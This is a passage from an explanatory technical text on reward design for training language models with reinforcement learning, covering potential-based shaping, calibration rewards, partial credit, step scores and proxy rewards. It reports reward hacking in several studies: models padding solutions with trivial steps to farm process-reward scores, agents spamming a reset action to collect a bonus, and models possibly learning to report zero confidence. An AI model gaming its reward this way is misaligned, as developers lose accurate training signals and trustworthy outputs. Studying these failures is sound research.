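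The developer can also credit each step only with the change in potential that it causes. If a solution's estimated chance of success goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and then drops to 0.2, the first step gets +0.3 and the second −0.4, which separates the sound step from the error. But cancellation no longer keeps the best behaviour unchanged, because each step's credit excludes the later rewards that would have offset its own. The update is still right on average if the estimates are accurate, but if they are wrong, the model learns to write steps that raise the estimate without improving the chance of success.

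### Agents that are still learning

Many useful bonuses depend on what the agent has already experienced. A bonus for visiting a new place, for instance, disappears once the agent has been there, so the current state alone doesn't determine it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem to such bonuses by treating learning itself as the task. The state now includes the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards, and the potential can measure what the agent knows as well as where it is:

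$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential $\phi$ takes the history $h_t$ as input, and the sum telescopes as before. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form guarantees this in every setting. The result applies directly to meta-learning, where one system trains another to be a good learner.

Lidayan and colleagues' test used a gambling task with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The learner had ten pulls and didn't know which machine was which. Without an added term, the meta-learning system started out with learners that switched machines too much, and took a long time to correct this. The researchers sped it up with a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. When they gave that number directly as a bonus instead,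 the system settled on learners that stuck with the first machine to pay out, even when it was the 10% machine.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer cares about the final policy and not the reward earned along the way, so the potential must also have an upper bound and never fall during training. The bonus left to collect then eventually drops below any given amount. From that point on, the best policy for the combined reward earns a task reward within that amount of what the best policy for the task earns.

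Lidayan and colleagues compared added reward terms in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car loses 1 point per time step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Rewarding it for its distance from the bottom of the valley produced policies that avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Turning that distance into a standard potential prevented this but didn't help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car may have been penalised for rolling back after going uphill. The version that worked used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

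The guarantee applies only to the policy that training eventually reaches. It doesn't specify how many training steps that takes, so a short run could end while the bonus still affects behaviour.

Forbes and colleagues report a larger failure in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. They tried three existing methods of converting a standard exploration bonus so that it would leave the best policies unchanged. Two of the methods subtract each bonus later in the episode, and the third fades the bonus out over training. None of the converted bonuses did better than the original, even though the original can alter the best policy. Their own method, which adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is preferred, did beat the original. In practice it relies on the agent's learned estimates of future reward, so how well it protects the best policies depends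 on how good those estimates are.

### When a learner misses the best policy

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether an agent can exploit a reward with a fixed cap. In the main task, a grid puzzle, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent also had three needs, which it relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening or closing doors. Each need started at 0.5 and usually grew a little at every step. The agent's total drive $D$ was the sum of the squared needs, which started at 0.75, and Metoyer rewarded the agent for every reduction in $D$.

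These rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent can't collect more than 0.75 in total, however it behaves. The reward is close to potential-based shaping with a potential of $-D$, but it doesn't discount the later state, and the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. Ng and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all its needs to zero. With this action available, agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

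An agent could earn more by solving the puzzle than by giving up. Without reaching the goal it could earn at most 0.75, and Metoyer found a solution worth more than that on each of the 200 layouts checked for each puzzle. In the main puzzle with the reset available, the best solutions found were worth at least 1.46 after discounting and used the reset once or twice on the way to the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and their choice of actions stayed close to random.

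Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that an agent acting almost at random already presses the reset often enough to collect nearly the whole bonus. The reward for reaching the goal is rare by comparison, and the frequent rewards for relief may obscure it. The figures for one setting of the main puzzle show how much the reset changed the value of the same added reward.

| Training setup | Runs that solved the puzzle |
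|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| With needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| With needs and a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

Some agents without a reset action also failed by the standard of their own reward. When the needs grew fastest, 9 of 10 agents repeatedly picked up the key while the other two needs rose. These agents ended with a negative total reward, averaging about −0.9 after discounting.

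The effect is large, but the evidence comes from two small puzzles and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer made the comparison with the best solutions only after the experiments, and notes that changing how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour might change the outcome. The experiments also didn't include the exact potential-based form. Under that form, every episode would have earned the same total from the needs, but each reset would still have given an immediate reward, so it isn't clear that the agents would have learned any better.

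Metoyer speculates that a score the model assigns to itself could cause similar trouble in GRPO when the task reward is rare, but has no evidence from language models. If the grader scored only whole outputs, an exactly potential-based term would cancel before it reached the update and so couldn't cause this trouble, but a self-assigned score that differs between rollouts would still reach the update.

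### Calibration rewards

Calibration rewards leave the best answer unchanged, but they differ between rollouts and so can affect training under GRPO. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage this, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model has good reason to believe.

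Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. They then subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores −0.64.

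At first sight, the model might do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which avoids the penalty altogether. The expected score shows that this doesn't pay. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form is largest when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected score is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be correct still has the highest expected score. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is less than the expected score of any answer that has a chance of being right and is given with confidence $q = p$.

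Not every rule that rewards honest confidence can replace the squared error. The logarithmic score, a popular alternative, adds $\ln q$ to the reward when the answer is correct and $\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. Honest reporting is still best for any given answer, but the expected total reward is different.

| Chance of being correct | Best expected score, squared error | Best expected score, logarithmic |
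|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a model with an even chance of being right loses 0.19 on average. It could avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence. This deliberate mistake scores better on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded, and Damani and colleagues show that other scoring rules can work if their penalties are bounded.

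The weight matters too. If a developer multiplies the squared error by $w$, the best expected score becomes $p - w\,p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ throughout the range only if $w$ is at most 1. With a weight of 2, a deliberate mistake scores higher than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Potential-based shaping has no such limit, because its total cancels at any weight.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, grouped by confidence.

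| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
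| | Correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the tasks used in training, the added term greatly reduced the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other tasks, models trained on correctness alone were worse calibrated than the base model, while models trained with the calibration reward were better calibrated than both. But an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that their model could give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

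The models trained on correctness alone had not been trained to state their confidence, so they were a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues also trained a stronger one, a separate model that judged whether the answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, close to the calibration reward's results, and in mathematics it was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On other tasks the calibration reward had the lower error, and it doesn't require running a second large model.

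Damani and colleagues had also prompted their model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, they added and removed the reasoning at test time. On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone still had an error of 0.34 when told to reason about its uncertainty. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 without that reasoning, so most of the gain came from the reward.

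The proof for calibration rewards, like the one for potential-based shaping, concerns the best policy, and a learner could still fail to reach it. If the model reports zero confidence, a correct answer earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as a wrong one. In a group of rollouts that all report zero confidence, the reward would not favour the correct ones. This follows from the formula, and there is no sign of it in the HotpotQA training run, where correctness and calibration both improved smoothly. But that model started out right about 40% of the time. On problems that a model almost never solves, reporting zero confidence is the easiest way to raise its score, and it could learn to do so before it learns to solve them.

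## When does rewarding partial progress help a language model learn?

A model that almost never solves a problem learns almost nothing from a reward for correctness alone, because nearly all its attempts get the same score. Developers have tried to give failed attempts different scores from one another by giving credit for each requirement an answer meets, scoring individual reasoning steps, or adding a bonus for exploration. Under the theory of optimal rewards, these additional rewards can help a limited learner, but the theory doesn't specify which ones will.

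### Credit for each requirement

Many tasks have several requirements. A program has to pass every test in a suite, and a reply may have to follow several instructions. The developer can reward only the outputs that meet all the requirements, or give part of the reward for each one met.

Suppose a task has an easy requirement and a hard one, and partial credit gives 0.5 for meeting each. The table shows the advantages in two groups of four attempts.

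| Group | Requirements met | Advantage, partial credit | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | easy only | +0.866 | 0 |
| | easy only | +0.866 | 0 |
| | neither | −0.866 | 0 |
| | neither | −0.866 | 0 |
| Second | both | +1.225 | +1.5 |
| | easy only | 0 | −0.5 |
| | easy only | 0 | −0.5 |
| | neither | −1.225 | −0.5 |

In the first group, the model learns something about the easy requirement from partial credit and nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. In the second, the all-or-nothing reward makes the half-right answers less likely, while partial credit doesn't change how likely they are. The better choice depends on whether half-right answers help the model reach right ones or hinder it.

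*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out when rewards for partial progress hinder learning. It distinguishes the proxy reward used in training from the ground truth reward, which captures exactly what the designer wants, and calls any difference between the two a reward error. If only fully correct answers matter, giving 0.5 for a half-right one is a reward error.

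In their mathematical model, the policy answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of outputs. Each output $y$ has a logit, a number that determines its probability $\pi(y)$ relative to the others. In the simplest case, where the outputs have no features in common, training changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\left[\,r(y) - V\,\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. The term in brackets is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Because the advantage is multiplied by the output's probability, a common output with a small advantage can gain probability faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

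Shang and colleagues use this to sort reward errors by their effect on the ground truth reward.

| Reward error | Effect |
|---|---|
| An output gets the wrong reward, but one below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, because the output wouldn't attract probability (unless it is the best output) |
| An output that the policy hardly ever produces gets the wrong reward | Benign, because it has almost no influence on training |
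| A likely output of middling quality gets a low reward | Can be beneficial, because the policy moves towards the best output instead |
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |

The last row covers partial credit for half-right answers. The fully correct answer still earns the highest reward, so the best policy is the one the designer wants, but a learner may fail to reach it, as in Metoyer's puzzles.

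### How a mediocre answer holds up learning

Shang and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with five outputs. The best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the other three −1 each. The policy started with a 50% chance of producing the mediocre output and a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of producing the best one.

When the best output has a probability of 5%, the policy's average reward is 0. Under the formula, the best output's logit then grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre output's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

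In the simulation, the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. By then the policy's average reward was close to 0.8, so the mediocre output had almost no advantage, and the best output was too rare for its advantage to have much effect. When Shang and colleagues lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The rarer the best output was at the start, the more time this saved.

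The main theorem compares how long the policy takes to get close to the best possible score under each of the two rewards. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best output. If the mediocre output keeps its true reward, the time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$. If the mediocre output gets the lowest reward instead, the time is at most proportional to $p^{-1}$. The difference can be arbitrarily large if $p$ is small enough.

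The guaranteed delay grows slowly in relative terms, because the ratio of the two bounds is proportional to $p^{-1/13}$. Doubling that ratio requires a starting probability $p$ that is 8,192 times smaller. These are only bounds, so the real delay could be longer. The full theorem also assumes that the policy starts with more than an 88% chance of producing the mediocre output, although training stalled in the simulation from a starting chance of 50%.

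The theory leaves out a lot of what happens in practice. It covers a single prompt and a simple linear policy instead of a neural network, and it uses exact averages instead of estimates from a few sampled attempts. It also doesn't cover rewards for steps within an output.

The assumption that outputs share no features matters most for partial credit. When Shang and colleagues relaxed it, they found that a mediocre output needn't delay learning if it resembles the best one, because making either one more likely also makes the other more likely. If the two are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary. If their features are opposed, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output. Partial credit is therefore probably safer for a program one small fix away from passing every test than for a reply that follows one of two unrelated instructions.

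### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with GRPO. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, one of which was to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. The model made 96 attempts at each prompt, a large number for this kind of training.

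| At the start of training | 0.5 per instruction | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows one instruction much more often | It may learn only the easier one | It learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest |
| It follows both about equally often | It usually learns both | It usually learns both |
| Exceptions: it follows one much more often | It learned both quickly | It learned both with some pairs and failed with others |

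When one instruction was much easier, the all-or-nothing reward worked only if the model happened to produce enough fully correct answers. Success varied even between runs with the same random seed, because the GPU computations were not exactly repeatable. A developer who can sample only 8 or 16 attempts per prompt would probably see more failures.

The exceptions show that how easily a model learns to follow an instruction doesn't depend only on how often it follows that instruction at the start. In these cases, partial credit worked despite the large gap. The all-or-nothing reward tended to fail when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

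Shang and colleagues saw the same stalling on the easier instruction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. But they chose pairs of instructions that illustrated each outcome, so the results don't show how often partial credit causes trouble.

Once every attempt follows the easy instruction, partial credit gives a reward of either 0.5 or 1. Under the GRPO formula, these rewards produce the same advantages as 0 and 1, so from then on partial credit leads to the same updates as all-or-nothing rewards. A model that is still stuck has probably stopped producing answers that follow the hard instruction, and changing the reward at that point wouldn't help.

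A developer could instead start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing reward earlier. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiyou Sun and colleagues in which the model almost never produced a fully correct answer at first. In that experiment, making this switch worked better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Scores for reasoning steps

A maths problem usually has one answer rather than a list of requirements, but a developer can still reward partial progress by scoring the steps of a solution. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding each kind of score to a reward for correctness.

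To build the process reward model, they had a larger model complete each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correctness | 30.6% |
| Correctness and outcome score | 30.6% |
| Correctness and step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data, then worse |
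| Correctness and capped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correctness and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correctness and step scores, capped and differenced | 31.4% |

The outcome score made no difference, probably because the correctness check already provided the information that the outcome model was meant to predict. The step scores did serious damage because every step earned a positive amount, so the model learned to pad its solutions with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later steps shrank to single words and emoji, and even a step containing only the word "nothing" earned 0.13. One padded solution earned 146 in total, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

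A natural remedy is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each step or to divide the total reward by the solution's length. Gao and colleagues found that both methods could still reward some kinds of repetition more than a correct solution.

Capping worked better. This method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps lose points, so adding extra steps can't raise the total.

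Their other method rewarded each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first three score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their rewards are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The last step gets nothing because the correctness reward covers it. The rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and those from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. The total reward from any step onwards therefore depends only on that step's score and the final answer, so adding more steps after it doesn't increase the total.

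Together, the two methods beat rewarding correctness alone by 0.9 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found gains in nearly all their comparisons across six models, but the gains were small compared with the damage from the uncorrected scores.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that most graders of reasoning steps measured the wrong thing. A model searching for an answer may need to write trivial or even mistaken steps along the way, so rewarding only correct steps can discourage useful exploration. They rewarded each step for how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer:

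$$\text{progress}(a) = P_\mu(\text{correct} \mid s, a) - P_\mu(\text{correct} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the solution so far, $a$ is the next step, and $\mu$ is the prover, a model that tries to finish the solution from each point.

Rewarding the change in the chance of success at each step, rather than the chance itself, removes the reward for padding. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 at the start and 0.6 after the first step, and the model then repeats itself three times. Rewarding the chance after each step gives 0.6 four times, or 2.4 in total. Rewarding the change gives 0.3 for the first step and nothing for the repetition.

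Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of prover was critical. If the prover is the model being trained, the added reward changes nothing, because the policy gradient already credits each step with its effect on that model's success. A very weak prover fails from every point and a very strong one succeeds from every point, so neither shows much progress.

A convenient prover is the trained model given several attempts, with the best one selected. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, it succeeds at least once in $K$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the effect for a step that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.15, assuming perfect selection.

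| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best of 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A prover weaker than the model it helps to train can also work if its chance of success differs between good and bad steps, and if the steps that are good for the prover are broadly the same ones that are good for the trained model.

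Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's progress and used it to train models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Compared with training on outcome rewards, this took one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples and reached an accuracy more than 6% higher. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the starting model could not solve even in a very large number of attempts. Earlier automated step graders had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

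The method depends on crediting each step separately. If a developer summed accurate progress rewards into one score per output for GRPO, that score would only repeat the correctness reward.

### Step credit without a step grader

Learned step graders remain uncommon in training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, attribute this to reward hacking and the cost of having people label individual steps. Reward hacking was also a reason DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero.

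They also show that GRPO provides some step-level credit without one. Suppose four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the first, second and fourth begin with exactly the same words. Those words get pushes of +0.866, −0.866 and +0.866, so on balance the model becomes more likely to write them. A good step in a failed solution can therefore still become more likely, provided that the same text also begins some successful solutions.

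Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to scoring each shared opening by the average reward of the attempts that contain it. Shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

GRPO's version is flawed because the size of the update for an opening also depends on how many attempts share that opening. Training can even make most of a successful attempt's text less likely because the attempt began the same way as several failures. Correcting this flaw made training about twice as fast and improved results on reasoning tests.

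A developer who already uses GRPO can try this correction first, since it takes far fewer resources than training a process reward model. But the averages come from final scores, so when every attempt fails, every opening scores zero. Problems that the model never solves still need a separate measure of progress.

### Bonuses for exploration

An exploration bonus, like the recency bonus in Sorg's experiments, doesn't require the grader to recognise a good step. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) based a bonus for language models on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They argue that high entropy often marks the points where the model has to choose between lines of reasoning.

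In their simpler method, GRPO-S, a correct attempt $i$ earns

$$\hat r_i = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\frac{H_i}{\operatorname{mean}(H)}$$

where $H_i$ is its average entropy per token, the mean covers all the correct attempts at the same prompt, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, two correct attempts with entropies of 0.6 and 0.2 earn 1.25 and 0.75. They would have earned 1 each without the bonus, so it moves reward between correct attempts and leaves the total unchanged.

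A reward can penalize wrong attempts more heavily when the model was more confident in them. Attempts in a group can then get different scores even when they all fail, which partial credit can't achieve if none of them meets any requirement. But these scores reflect only the model's confidence. The model learns to be less sure of its wrong answers, which might help it find a better approach, but it gets no information about which approach is better.

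Tan and colleagues report that their methods beat GRPO, DAPO and earlier entropy-based methods on two years of AIME problems and on MATH-500. The comparison depends on how well the alternatives were tuned. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO scored only 21.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.4% for GRPO, although DAPO's developers designed it to improve on GRPO.

Tan and colleagues also argue that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, partly because the total reward for correct attempts stays the same. But their analysis of training assumes that differences in entropy between correct attempts fade over time. Until they do, training favors uncertain solutions over equally correct confident ones.

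### When random rewards work

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, describes the best-known case, from *Spurious Rewards* by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025). Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A developer who tested only the random reward could easily have concluded that it worked.

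Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Random rewards are as likely to favour a bad attempt as a good one, so their effects on training should roughly cancel out. One explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason by writing code.

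Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

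*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination affected its experiments, because none of its training datasets appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test problems. The paper proposes instead that random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, some researchers also attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because the bias from clipping seems too small to teach the model anything and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

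*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers further evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers gave models prompts made of random tokens and rewarded the responses at random. Accuracy after 500 training steps differed sharply when the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though they contained no real problem. The researchers suggest that the instruction brings out behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

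These results affect how much weight to give the gains from step scores and exploration bonuses. Gao and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both used Qwen models and compared their methods with correctness-only training on the same models. This comparison rules out the possibility that any training would have produced the gain, but it doesn't show that the content of the added score was responsible. An entropy bonus, for example, might help by changing the model's overall entropy, regardless of which attempts receive it.

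A control run could test this by shuffling the added scores. For GRPO-S, the developer would calculate the same bonuses but assign them at random among the correct attempts. If the model improves just as much, tying the bonus to uncertainty isn't what helped. *Checking the Checkers* also warns that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model, so the comparison should include problems published after the model's training data was collected.

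## When can a second measure correct a flawed main reward?

Partial credit and exploration bonuses help a model raise its main reward, so they don't correct that reward's flaws. The main reward can be flawed in two ways. It can leave out something the designer values. For example, a reward for matching the answer key doesn't measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning. The main reward can also increase with something that has no value. For example, a judge that favours wordy answers gives them higher scores.

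A second measure could correct a main reward that omits a feature or one that gives undeserved credit. To correct an omission, it has to detect the missing feature. Correcting undeserved credit requires cancelling that part of the score without changing the rest, so the designer needs to know how large that part is.

### Features the reward leaves out

Employers face the first problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, so critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

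In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The worker does some of the second task without extra pay. If the measurement is perfect, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction comes from the worker's cost of effort, and it equals how much effort the worker takes away from the second task for each extra unit spent on the first. The best bonus is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the bonus should be 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3 per unit instead, the bonus should be −0.5, even though the employer values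 the measured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a client hires a building contractor and can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete for the contractor's limited attention, and that the job is worthless to the client without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all the contractor's attention to punctuality, so the client should pay a fixed price.

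*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that this problem closely resembles specifying a reward for an AI system. A language model also does some useful work that the reward doesn't measure, because it writes readable text before reinforcement learning starts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, as the theory would predict for a reward that ignores readability. One remedy is to reward the missing feature directly, as the language term in R1 did. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to weaken the incentive for whatever competes with that feature, which a developer could do with a stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run.

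The comparison has limits, because a model does not have a fixed amount of effort to divide. Whether improving one quality of a text worsens another depends on the task. Under a length limit, a longer explanation of a solution leaves fewer tokens for checking it, but good spelling hardly interferes with correct arithmetic.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete reward. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy the system optimises includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

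The table traces one possible path for this system, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the proxy directs resources to attributes the system had neglected, so both scores go up. Later, each small gain in revenue and engagement uses resources that would do more good elsewhere.

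Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the eventual loss has no limit. The designer must value every attribute, and improving one must eventually mean sacrificing another. The proxy must omit at least one attribute, and the system must optimise the proxy fully. For any level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a bounded set. This means roughly that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable, which can result from diminishing returns. Finally, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

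The last condition limits what the theorem implies for a language model, because there is a limit to how unreadable an answer can be. Training also usually stops long before the model has maximised its reward. But the theorem shows why adding one missing feature to the reward may not be enough, because it still applies if the reward omits another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proposes two remedies for features that the proxy reward doesn't measure. The system could hold them constant while it improves the rest, or the designer could regularly revise the proxy to cover whatever matters most then. The paper proves that the second approach improves true utility as long as the steps are small and the system doesn't waste resources. The KL penalty is a rough version of the first remedy because it limits changes in the probabilities of outputs, and a small change in those can still make a large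 difference to a particular quality.

### Features the reward shouldn't include

Even a small undeserved reward can change which behaviour earns the most. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward $M$ at its goal but must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can earn $M$ again. The flawed reward also gives the agent $M/20$ per step for staying at an intermediate stage. If each cycle takes 100 steps, going to the goal earns about $M/100$ per step, so the agent does better by never leaving the intermediate stage.

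Length bias in a judge works in a similar way. Suppose a judge scores each answer by its quality plus 0.5 for every hundred surplus tokens, meaning tokens beyond what the question needs. The developer subtracts a length penalty with weight $w$ for each hundred surplus tokens. If $q$ is the answer's quality and $x$ is its surplus in hundreds of tokens, the total is

$$R = q + 0.5x - wx = q + (0.5 - w)\,x$$

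The table shows three answers to a question that needs 300 tokens. The second answer uses its extra tokens for a helpful example, and the third is mostly padding.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality | No penalty | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 300 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| With example | 500 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Padded | 900 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer scores highest even though it is the worst. A weight of 0.25 puts the best answer first but still ranks the padded one above the brief one. A weight of 0.5 cancels the bias exactly, so each total equals the answer's quality. A weight of 1 overcorrects and ranks the brief answer above the best one. For these three answers, any weight between about 0.33 and 0.75 gives the right order, so a developer doesn't have to estimate the bias exactly.

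The repair can fail on harder questions. Suppose another question needs 800 tokens, but the penalty still starts at 300 because the limit is the same for every question. The weight is 0.5.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality | Judge's score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 300 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Complete | 800 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Padded | 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

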